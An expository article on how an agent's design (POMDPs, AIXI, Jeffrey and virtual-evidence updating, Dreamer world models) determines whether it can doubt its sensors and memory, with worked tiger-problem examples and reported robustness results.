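# How an agent's design decides whether it doubts its own senses and memory

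## Agents that model the source of their own inputs

Some artificial agents choose actions using a world model, a probability distribution over how the environment works and how it produces the agent's inputs. Robots that plan under uncertainty work this way. So does AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that theorists still use as a reference point. Because the model covers how those inputs are produced, such an agent can in principle consider that a sensor reading or a stored memory is false. Whether it ever does, and whether the doubt changes its behaviour, depends on its design.

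Take a cleaning robot. Its camera shows a clean room, and its log contains an entry recording that it has already checked the camera. To doubt the picture, the robot needs a hypothesis under which the room is dirty and the camera shows a clean one anyway, and it has to give that hypothesis some probability. To doubt the log, it needs a hypothesis under which the camera never passed a check and the entry exists regardless. Standard designs usually have room for the first hypothesis and often none for the second, because the stored record is what the robot reasons from. ("Doubt" here means only that the agent gives a claim a probability below one.)

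Many learning agents have no hypotheses of either sort. Model-free agents learn from experience which actions lead to reward, without representing the environment. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that, under certain conditions, an agent of this type gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run. Their agent predicts its future reward directly from its past and never simulates the environment. It could learn that a certain kind of picture tends to precede low rewards, but it cannot represent the possibility that its camera is broken.

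### Readings, states and beliefs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent takes an action at each time step and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the observation is the data from its cameras and other sensors, and the reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that tests whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the sequence of all past actions and percepts. The agent's memory holds a record of the history, which can differ from the actual history if something damages the record.

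In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state of the world directly at every step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that this agent may be very unsure what its actions will do, but is never unsure what state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a finite set of possible observations and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. The agent sees only the observations and has to infer the state from them.

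It does so by keeping a belief state, a probability for each state the world might currently be in. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it computes its new probability for each state $s'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

Here $b$ is the old belief state, $T$ gives the chance that the action moves the world from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the observation model. The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to one.

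Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes in the opposite direction; an agent that runs into a wall stays put. At first, the agent assigns equal probability to the three ordinary squares. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent needed the sequence of moves and readings to infer that it was probably at the far end, because no single reading could distinguish the three ordinary squares.

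A correctly computed belief state $b$ contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so a POMDP agent can discard its log. The agent is no less dependent on memory, because it now relies on the stored probabilities instead of the log, and its update rule takes the old $b$ as given.

Beliefs affect behaviour through expected value. For each available action or plan, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action or plan with the highest total. Suppose the cleaning robot's room is as likely to be dirty as clean, and its camera has a 2 per cent chance of having frozen on an old picture of a clean room; otherwise it shows the room as it is. If the picture shows a clean room, three combinations are possible: working and clean (0.49), frozen and clean (0.01), and frozen and dirty (0.01). Dividing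 the last figure by the sum of all three gives a probability of just under 2 per cent that the room is dirty. If the penalty for leaving a dirty room is 100 points, the average penalty for stopping now is 1.96 points. A fresh check with a penalty of 1 point is better, provided it always exposes a frozen camera and lets the robot finish the job.

The robot can also use the log. In this example, a working camera always gets a "passed" entry, and a frozen one gets it by mistake one time in ten. After reading a "passed" entry, the robot puts the chance of a dirty room at about 0.2 per cent, and the expected penalty for stopping falls to 0.2 points. The robot still has some doubt, but no longer enough to change what it does. If the penalty were raised to 1,000 points, the check would become worthwhile again. But if the designers had the robot treat the entry as proof that the camera works, it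 would ignore the possibility of a frozen camera and would not check, however large the penalty.

### AIXI and the history it takes as given

A POMDP designer has to write down the states and the observation model in advance. AIXI does without this by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice of action at step $k$ in one line:

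$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one way the world might work, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. Given the agent's actions, the program produces observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at step $m$. The sums average over the percepts, which the agent does not control, and the maxima that alternate with them pick the best actions. Overall, AIXI weighs all computable environments by simplicity, keeps those that fit its history, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

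*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this weighted mixture AIXI's "world model" and notes that nobody can compute it. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules beforehand. Leike thinks AIXI describes what a very capable agent would do, ignoring computational details, but does not explain how to build one. That description is enough here, because the limits on what AIXI can doubt do not come from a shortage of computing power.

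AIXI's formula treats the percepts from step 1 to step $k-1$ as fixed, and sums over possible future percepts but not possible past ones. It includes only programs that reproduce the recorded sequence exactly, so Hutter credits AIXI with "perfect memory".

AIXI can still doubt that the room is clean. A program that simulates a dirty room and a frozen camera reproduces a run of clean pictures just as well as one that simulates a clean room, and AIXI gives weight to both. But no program in the sum can represent the picture at step 3 having differed from the one now on record, so AIXI cannot doubt that it received a clean picture.

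Whether the cleaning robot can doubt its log therefore depends on how the robot uses it. If the log is a file that the robot reads through an input port, the entry arrives as a percept, and some programs will account for it as an accurate record and others as a mistaken one. If the log is itself the history used in the formula, nothing in the formula allows the robot to doubt it.

### Four design choices

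The usual rule for updating on evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, raises the probability of the evidence statement to one and adjusts everything else to match. Designers decide which statement the agent treats as evidence. It can be "the room is clean", as in a problem where the state is visible, or "the camera delivered a clean picture", as in a POMDP. An agent whose memory the environment can rewrite would do better with "my memory now contains a record of a clean picture", which holds even if the record is false. Each of these statements assumes less than the one before, so the agent can doubt more but also has more to model. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule that lets the evidence remain uncertain, but something other than the rule has to set the evidence's probability.

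An agent that is certain of what it observed can still doubt what the observation implies, but only if one of its hypotheses describes how the observation could mislead. In the corridor above, the goal square always looks like the goal, so an ordinary-looking reading reduces the agent's probability of being there to exactly zero. If the observation model let the goal look ordinary one time in ten, that probability would still be nearly 0.05 after the first move east. The agent would reason in the same way, but its model would include a way for the reading to mislead. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable way for a camera to fail. Yet each hypothesis is a rule that turns actions into percepts, so none of them describes the agent's own memory or reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like this "dualistic"; another common name is Cartesian. They stand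 outside their environment and interact with it only through inputs and outputs, whereas an embedded agent is made of parts that the environment can alter. Leike considers the dualistic picture accurate for a program that plays chess and often false for an agent in the real world.

Even if the robot has its probabilities right, it still matters what its goal is about. In the POMDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, the reward depends on the state of the world and the action, so the robot loses points when the room is dirty, whatever the camera shows. AIXI's reward is part of the percept. If the cleaning robot's score depended only on the picture, its 2 per cent doubt about the room would not affect its decision, because the picture is clean and it would expect to lose no points by stopping. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that most goals people care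 about concern what happens and cannot be expressed in terms of what an agent observes. An extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them.

An agent can update on its input and then pick the best single act, or it can pick a policy, a complete rule from inputs to actions, before any input arrives. In an ordinary POMDP with sound memory, the two methods lead to the same behaviour, because the best policy already contains the best act for every belief state the agent might reach. They can lead to different behaviour when the same input reaches the agent in several situations that it cannot tell apart. This is a form of self-locating uncertainty, uncertainty about who, where or when one is. For the robot, "what should I do, given this log entry?" and "what should robots with logs like mine do whenever they find such an entry?"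 may then have different answers. An updateless agent answers the second question, using its prior probabilities.

### Doubt about data and doubt about the model

So far the robot has had to judge whether a particular reading was true. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque describe a robot that measures its distance from a wall. A reading of 3.1 metres does not guarantee that the wall is 3.1 metres away, but it should make the robot more confident that it is, and further readings may make the measurement reliable enough to use. An agent can handle this kind of doubt about data with a fixed observation model. Kaelbling and colleagues assume such a model, since their planner starts from a complete and correct model of how the world behaves.

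An agent that doubts its model doubts whether its predictions are accurate, including its predictions of how often the sensor is wrong. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) uses the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, an extension of the POMDP that makes the unknown probabilities part of the hidden state. The agent's hypotheses include counts of how often each reading has followed each situation, and the agent uses the ratios of these counts as the probabilities.

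Two robots can doubt the same data equally but differ in how much they doubt their models. Suppose one robot has counted 9 dirty pictures and 1 clean one from dirty rooms, and another has counted 90 and 10. Both put the chance that a dirty room produces a clean picture at 0.1, and they doubt a single clean picture equally. If each then learns of one more dirty room that produced a clean picture, the first robot's estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 0.18, while the second's rises only to 11 in 101, or 0.11.

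The robot does not normally learn which rooms were dirty. The counts depend on the true state, which it never sees, so it can only hold beliefs about the counts. Katt and colleagues warn that the ratios of the true counts converge on the right probabilities, but the agent's beliefs about those counts may not. A robot with only a camera could watch rooms for years without learning how often the camera is wrong.

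A surprising reading might come from a change in the world or a faulty camera, and an agent of AIXI's type doesn't assess the two separately. Each environment it considers includes a description of how the camera behaves, and the agent shifts weight between these environments as readings arrive. Leike notes that a single contradictory percept rules out a deterministic environment, while an unlikely percept only lowers the weight of an environment that contains chance. This works well as long as the true environment is in the collection, which Leike's thesis assumes throughout. If it is missing, the weights still sum to one, so a robot that considers only working and frozen cameras, but whose camera is actually sending pictures of the room next door, will divide all its confidence between two wrong explanations.

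## How an agent reasons about an unreliable sensor

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem, a small game that Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate POMDP planning, shows how much an agent can lose by trusting a sensor too much. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and at first has no idea which is which. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can instead give up 1 point to listen, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

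Suppose it listens once and hears the tiger on the left. If $p$ is its probability that the tiger really is there, opening the door on the right is worth, on average,

$$10p-100(1-p)=110p-100$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.909. After one reading $p$ is 0.85, so opening the door loses 6.5 points on average. An agent that takes the reading as fact sets $p$ to 1, expects to gain 10 points, and opens at once. An agent with an observation model listens again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, its belief becomes

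$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}=0.970$$

and opening is now worth 6.7 points. If it hears the tiger on the right, the two readings cancel out and the agent is back at 0.5.

The threshold of 0.909 assumes that the agent can leave both doors closed and score zero, a choice Kaelbling and colleagues don't offer. With one decision left, their agent must either open a door or lose a point to listen, so it opens once $p$ passes 0.90. In the long-run version of the game, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, and later rewards count for less. The best plan is then to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This agent listens about 2.7 times and scores about 4 points per round. If the game ended after one round, it would do better to wait for a lead of three, which scores about 5.2 points, but in a repeated game each extra listen delays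 the next reward. With a sensor that is right only 65 per cent of the time, the lead it needs in the repeated game rises from two to five.

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it sees a reading before it chooses. Suppose the agent that has heard the tiger once on the left can also walk away for 0 points. A second reading will agree with the first with probability 0.745, and opening the right-hand door will then be worth 6.7 points on average. If the readings disagree, the agent walks away. The second reading is therefore worth about 5 points, more than the 1 point deducted for listening. An agent that took the first reading as fact would value the second at zero, because no reading could move $p$ away from 1.

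A POMDP planner does this calculation as part of ordinary planning. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes learns that it was in a dead end. In the tiger problem, opening a door also makes the agent's earlier observations out of date, because the tiger then moves. With two steps left, an agent can therefore always do at least as well by listening first as by opening a door immediately.

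### What a reading reveals about the sensor

A single number, 0.85, describes the tiger sensor completely. Bacchus and colleagues allow for much richer descriptions. They represent each use of a sensor by a displayed value and a true value, and the agent sees only the displayed one. Suppose the agent knows the error never exceeds 2 units, and it collects many readings ranging from 2.8 to 3.1. It can conclude that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8, and further readings of 3 will never narrow that range. To learn more from repeated readings, it also needs probabilities for errors of different sizes.

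These probabilities can depend on the circumstances. In one example, a room may or may not contain a book, its light may be on or off, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent's sensor can detect the book only when the light is on. If it detects the book, the agent should become certain that the light is on. But an agent that updated only on "there is a book in the room" would leave the probability of the light being on at one half, since books are just as common in dark rooms. The agent has learned that its sensor detected a book, which is also evidence about the conditions in which the sensor was working.

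An agent can discover a fault in its sensor in the same way.

### A sensor that may be stuck

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tiger sensor has been stuck from the start on a side chosen at random. A stuck sensor gives the same reading every time, wherever the tiger is. Otherwise the sensor works as before. After $n$ readings, all of them "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is

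$$\frac{0.95\times0.85^{n}+0.025}{0.95\times(0.85^{n}+0.15^{n})+0.05}$$

The 0.025 in the numerator is the chance that the sensor is stuck on the left. That chance is the same if the tiger is on the right, so 0.025 appears twice in the denominator.

| Identical "left" readings | Belief if the model has only noise | Belief if the sensor may be stuck | Probability that it is stuck | Average result of opening |
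|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.050 | −8.4 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.066 | +3.3 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.079 | +5.1 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.947 | 0.106 | +4.2 |
| 9 | above 0.9999 | 0.907 | 0.185 | −0.2 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.712 | 0.576 | −21.7 |

The agent's belief peaks at the third reading. By the ninth it has dropped below 0.909, and opening the door loses points again. A working sensor makes mistakes, so it is less likely to produce a run of identical readings the longer the run gets, while a stuck sensor produces one every time. As the agent comes to think that the sensor is stuck, it has less reason to believe any of the readings, including the early ones, and its belief falls back towards one half.

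After three "left" readings, a fourth "left" lowers the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.956 to 0.953. A fourth reading of "right" instead raises that belief to 0.970, which is higher than any number of unanimous "left" readings from this sensor could raise it. A stuck sensor always gives the same reading, so after a "right" the agent knows that the sensor works and can give the three "left" readings their full weight.

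The agent also has to remember more. When noise was the only problem, it only had to store how many more readings favored one answer than the other. Now counts of two to none and three to one produce different beliefs, 0.939 and 0.970, even though the difference is two in both cases. The agent must therefore also store whether the sensor has ever given both answers.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrated the same effect with a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is right 70 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time whichever country they come from. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 0.95 after five consecutive positive tests, then falls towards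 one half with further positive tests.

For police line-ups, Gunn and colleagues assume, based on experiments with witnesses, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Even with one biased line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses provide weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues chose these rates of bias for illustration but suspect that the real rates are higher. They also assume that a biased line-up misleads every witness in the same way.

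The more accurate a working sensor is, the less suspicious an agent should be of a run of identical readings. If the tiger sensor were right 999 times in 1,000, with the same 5 per cent chance of being stuck, the agent's belief would be 0.975 after both the second identical reading and the ninth. A working sensor that accurate rarely contradicts itself, so identical readings are weak evidence of whether it is stuck.

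### Noise, lasting faults and deception

When noise affects each reading independently, the errors tend to cancel out, so an agent that faces no other problem can make up for a poor sensor by listening more. A lasting fault affects all the readings together, so the agent has to work out the sensor's condition as well as the tiger's position.

What an agent should conclude from its readings depends on how the sensor fails. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80 per cent of the contaminated pots were British, a long run of positives would leave the probability of British origin at 0.8 instead of 0.5, because contamination would itself be evidence of British origin. If the test still worked slightly on contaminated pots, belief would fall at first, then rise towards 1 as results accumulated from what was now clearly a weaker test. Similarly, a robot that works out that its sensor is badly worn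 might do well to keep using it. If a sensor can stick partway through a series of readings, an early disagreement shows only that it was working at that point.

A deceiver chooses the sensor's readings to make the agent do something. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the sensor is controlled by a deceiver who wants the agent to open the tiger's door and knows that it trusts three readings against one. When the tiger is on the right, the deceiver sends "left, left, left, right". If the sensor otherwise works normally, an agent that allows for the deceiver should respond to this sequence by assigning a probability of only 0.62 to the tiger being on the left, and opening the right-hand door would lose about 31 points on average. An agent that considers only noise and stuck sensors would assign "left" a probability of 0.970 and open that door. The one differing reading rules out a stuck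 sensor but not a deceiver, who can include it on purpose.

An agent can measure noise, and perhaps the rate at which sensors stick, by testing many sensors. It can't measure a deceiver in quite the same way, because the deceiver chooses readings based on how the agent will respond. If the agent starts to demand four readings against one, a deceiver who finds out will send four against one.

### Faults the agent has ruled out

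Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior probability of zero, however well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

Suppose an agent's model contains only independent noise, and the agent hears "left" 86 times in a row. Even with the tiger on the left, a working sensor would produce this run less than once in a million attempts. The agent still becomes more certain that the tiger is on the left with every reading, because its model allows only a tiger on the left or a tiger on the right, and the left explains the readings far better. An agent that started with a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor was stuck would by now consider a stuck sensor more likely than not. That starting probability can be very low, but it must be above zero.

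Designers cannot list every possible fault, so they might want to add a catch-all hypothesis for "something else is wrong". It would have to predict something, though. A catch-all that treats each reading as the toss of a coin would be useless against a stuck sensor. It gives nine "left" readings in a row a chance of 1 in 512, while a working sensor produces them 23 per cent of the time when the tiger is on the left. The run would count against the catch-all and in favour of the working sensor. (A neural network that learns its observation model from recordings can have a similar gap if no recording shows the fault.)

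### A second sensor

After nine identical readings, the agent assigns "left" a probability of 0.907 and would rather walk away than open a door. It could spend points on a tenth reading from the same sensor. Another "left" would lower that probability to 0.895, and the agent would still walk away. Only a "right", which has a 12 per cent chance, would change its decision, by showing that the sensor works. The tenth reading is therefore worth about 1.2 points.

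Suppose the agent could instead take one reading from a second sensor of the same make, which might also be stuck but whose faults are independent of the first sensor's. The second sensor has a 77 per cent chance of also giving "left", which would raise the agent's belief to 0.980. This reading is worth about 6 points, five times as much as another from the old sensor. The agent would have done better to use both sensors from the beginning, because one "left" from each gives a belief of 0.961, higher than any run of identical readings from a single sensor could produce.

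*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a discussion of evidence in court, gives a similar example of an eyewitness whose story would clear the defendant but is strange enough to sound invented. If a second, independent witness tells the same story, the two accounts together can be stronger evidence than the sum of their separate contributions, because two liars are unlikely to invent the same unusual story separately. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if the witnesses had talked beforehand.

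Two sensors can also fail together. If they share a cable and stick only when it fails, both on the same side, then a "left" from each gives 0.939, the same as two "left" readings from one sensor. Extra sensors also don't help against a deceiver who controls all of them. Before consulting a second sensor, the agent should therefore consider what could make both wrong at once.

### Uncertainty about the observation itself

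So far, the agent has doubted the tiger's position and the sensor's condition, but never that it heard "left". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that updating with this kind of certainty assumes the agent is perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, so that it is certain to update on the evidence statement exactly when that statement is true.

Richard Jeffrey's more general rule is for agents that are not so lucky. His example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The person looking at it may come away thinking that the cloth is probably green, without being able to name anything they are now certain of that would justify exactly that degree of confidence. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability of green as given and works out what should happen to everything else. If $G$ is "the cloth is green", $q$ is its new probability and $B$ is any other statement, then

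$$P_{\text{new}}(B)=q\,P(B\mid G)+(1-q)\,P(B\mid \text{not }G)$$

A cloth is equally likely to be green or blue, and it comes from a new batch with probability 0.8 if it is green and 0.2 if it is blue. If a glance raises the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of the new batch rises from 0.5 to 0.62. When $q$, the new probability of green, is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary updating.

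*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) explains that the rule assumes the observation leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged. If a glance also reveals something about the weave, it might change how likely a green cloth is to be from the new batch, and then the rule gives the wrong answer. Ordinary updating makes a similar assumption. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that learning a statement is true can also change our views about what makes it true, and develops a Jeffrey-style rule that adjusts both.

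The result of Jeffrey's rule can also depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. If one glance puts the probability of green at 0.7 and a later one puts it at 0.6, the final probability is 0.6. In the opposite order, it is 0.7. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes this as the second piece of evidence overwriting the first, and credits Diaconis and Zabell with establishing the general result in 1982. Order can also matter when the evidence concerns different but related statements. If the agent sets the probability of green to 0.6 and then that of the new batch to 0.6, the probability of green ends up at 0.623. In the opposite order, it ends up at 0.6.

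Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl championed, avoids this. It describes the glance by how much more likely that glance would be if the cloth were green than if it were blue. A glance that moves the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.7 has a ratio of 7 to 3, and one that would move it from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 3 to 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 7 to 2, or a probability of 0.78, whichever glance comes first. The agent is now certain that the glance happened, rather than certain of the colour, even if it can't describe the glance any further.

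The two rules can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent is back in front of the doors with a working sensor. It has heard one clear "left" and then something muffled, which it takes to be "left" with 80 per cent certainty. Under Jeffrey's rule, 0.8 is the final probability that the second reading was "left". The agent already expected another "left" with probability 0.745, so it has learned very little. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises only from 0.85 to 0.876, which is too low to justify opening the other door. If the 80 per cent is instead virtual evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, the agent combines it with what it already expected. Its belief then rises to 0.933, which is high enough to justify opening the door.

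The right rule depends on where the 80 per cent came from. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving one. If an audio module calculated the figure from the sound alone, starting with both readings equally likely, the agent should multiply it in. But if the figure already takes the first reading into account, multiplying would count that reading twice.

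Virtual evidence also has an advantage when pieces of evidence contradict each other outright. Jeffrey's rule keeps the later piece, while a method based on likelihoods, such as virtual evidence, gives the combination a probability of zero. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* points out that this zero can be a sign that the model is wrong.

### Whether anything has to be certain

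Jeffrey went beyond his rule by denying that every rational change of belief must start from an observation that the agent becomes certain of, a position he called radical probabilism. Its defenders ask their opponents to name the certain observation in the case of the cloth. The person isn't certain that the cloth is green, and even "I am looking at cloth" is only very probable. The observation can't be the light that reached their eyes either, because they have no detailed knowledge of it. The retina processes the signal before passing it on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes what arrives. There is no obvious point at which the signal stops being part of the outside world and becomes an observation. Even if some part of the brain did give a statement a probability of 1, the next noisy connection would soon reduce it to 0.99.

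Bayesians sometimes argue that an agent has to update in the ordinary way because otherwise a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that is bound to lose money. Radical probabilists answer that this argument works only if the bookmaker knows beforehand how the agent will update. An agent that can predict its own updates has reason to keep its conditional probabilities fixed, but that permits Jeffrey's rule as well as ordinary updating. An agent that cannot predict them has more freedom. Agents that reason about mathematics are often in this position, because they can change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. For example, a quick test might leave an agent almost sure that a large number is prime.

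The reply is to include all the noise in the model. The agent's evidence can be "my inference program received this message", and the model can assign some probability to that message arriving even if the sensor sent a different one. In the muffled case, let the evidence be the exact sound that arrived, which is four times as likely after a "left" as after a "right". An agent that is certain this sound arrived and updates on it in the ordinary way reaches 0.933, the same result as with virtual evidence. On this view, updating has to start from some evidence that the agent treats as certain. Any later error is a failure of the updating machinery, and engineers can guard against it by running the same computation on separate hardware and comparing the results.

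For sensors, the reply is convincing. Doubting individual readings is also a poor substitute for a hypothesis about the sensor, because it doesn't help the agent detect that the sensor is stuck. If the agent treats each "left" as a separate piece of virtual evidence with a ratio of 4 to 1, which is more cautious than the sensor's actual 17 to 3, nine of them still raise its belief above 0.9999. An agent that is certain it received nine "left" messages, but allows that a stuck sensor could have produced them all, reaches only 0.907.

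The richer model is harder to build because it has to include every way a message could go wrong, and it assigns zero probability to any fault it leaves out. Virtual evidence lets an agent update without such a model, but someone still has to decide that the muffled sound deserves a ratio of 4 to 1. The case for radical probabilism is stronger when an agent changes its mind by thinking, because the agent usually can't work out how likely each result of a computation is before running it. The reply applies only to the claim that the program received a particular message at a particular moment. If the agent looks up that message in its log an hour later, it also has to trust the log.

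## What learned world models do with corrupted observations

The tiger sensor had a known accuracy, but nobody could specify the probability of every camera image in every room, so robots that use images usually learn their world models from recorded experience. That training also determines how much a robot trusts an image.

### How a Dreamer agent works

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have built a family of such agents under the name Dreamer. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, set out the equations of the third version, DreamerV3. Three of them describe how it handles a new frame:

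$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$$

The agent first updates $h_t$, a running summary of its history, using its last action $a_{t-1}$ and its previous estimate of the situation, $z_{t-1}$. A transition model $p$ predicts the present situation from this summary alone. When the new frame arrives, an encoder network compresses it into a list of numbers, $x_t$, and the network $q$ combines these with the summary to produce the new estimate $z_t$. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state, which serves as a belief state. In DreamerV3, $z_t$ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and training alone determines what they represent.

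During training, other networks reconstruct the frame and predict the reward from the latent state, so the state must keep information useful for both. The training objective also pulls the prediction $p$ towards the estimate $q$ and, a tenth as strongly, $q$ towards $p$.

The agent learns to act in imagination. It starts from a latent state based on real frames and uses $p$ to predict the next 15 steps without new frames, feeding each predicted state back into $p$. An actor network learns which actions lead to high rewards in these imagined futures, and a critic network learns to estimate the value of each state. DreamerV3 does all its planning in advance this way. Its deployed actor picks an action from the current latent state, while TD-MPC2, a related agent, searches through imagined futures before it acts (*VIGOR*, 2026).

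*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced the newest version, Dreamer 4, which keeps the same division of labour but uses a larger transformer network to predict what comes next. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that its author has since updated, Dreamer 4's world model is accurate enough for a policy to learn entirely in imagination.

### Where a false frame enters

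A false frame enters through $q$ and changes $z_t$, which the actor uses to pick the current action. The next summary also depends on $z_t$, so the error can persist after the false frame has passed.

Two features of the design could limit the damage. The network $q$ sees the summary as well as the frame, so it can learn to rely on the summary when a frame is uninformative. The pull towards the prediction also discourages estimates that stray far from it. (Ha and Schmidhuber's world model of 2018, a forerunner of Dreamer, had neither safeguard at this stage. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that it inferred each latent state from the current frame alone.)

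However, both safeguards depend on training. If every training frame was accurate, nothing in training taught $q$ when to override a clear picture. Training the model to reconstruct frames can make this problem worse because, as *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) notes, it encourages the latent state to retain irrelevant detail from a corrupted image.

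A Dreamer agent can be unsure what is in front of its camera, because $q$ produces probabilities. But it usually has no variable for the camera's condition, so it cannot doubt the camera itself. A model could learn such a variable if its training recordings contained long camera faults, since tracking the fault would help it predict the next frame. Without such recordings, the camera's condition is probably an "unknown unknown", the term that *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses for relevant quantities that are missing from the observations and so never enter the latent state.

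### Missing data, noise and attacks

World models can still perform well when data goes missing. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested a team of agents that shared a world model, replacing one agent's sound input with zeros on half of the steps. The team's success rate fell only from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent, because the model could carry its earlier estimate of the target forward until the sound returned. Another version also had a world model but joined all its inputs into one long list, and its success rate dropped to 30.9 per cent, so the way a model combines its inputs matters a great deal.

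*DREAMer-VXS* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a vehicle that explores with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres reduced its performance by 8 per cent, against 23 and 31 per cent for two model-free agents, SAC and TD3. Blocking a fifth of the beams reduced its performance by 15 per cent, against 32 and 41 per cent. The preprint attributes the advantage to both the world model and the agent's memory. Standard versions of SAC and TD3 have no memory, so a model-free agent with memory would be a fairer comparison.

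These tests are fairly easy, since random errors tend to average out and scattered gaps are short. *MEMBOT* (2025) argues that few studies test sensor dropout systematically and that most ignore prolonged outages.

Attacks do far more damage than random noise. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated control tasks. The attacker had full knowledge of the agent's networks and could change each pixel slightly. They averaged the scores over a range of perturbation sizes, with a maximum score of 1. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole, the original Dreamer scored 0.94 with clean images, 0.80 with random noise, and 0.40 under an attack that made each frame clash with the transition model's prediction. On ten robot-arm tasks, the same attack cut its average success rate from 100 to 55 per cent, while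 random noise cut it only to 92.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which frames they attacked, using four of the control tasks. Dreamer's scores were:

| Frames affected | Random noise | Attack on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.911 | 0.585 |
| First half of the episode | 0.917 | 0.748 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.942 | 0.802 |
| Every second frame | 0.921 | 0.803 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.966 | 0.950 |
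| Every sixth frame | 0.966 | 0.963 |

With three clean frames between attacks, the agent recovered almost completely. Attacks in the first half did more harm than attacks in the second, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors that persist in the latent state. That is plausible, but a walker that falls early also has more time left to lose points, even if its latent state has recovered.

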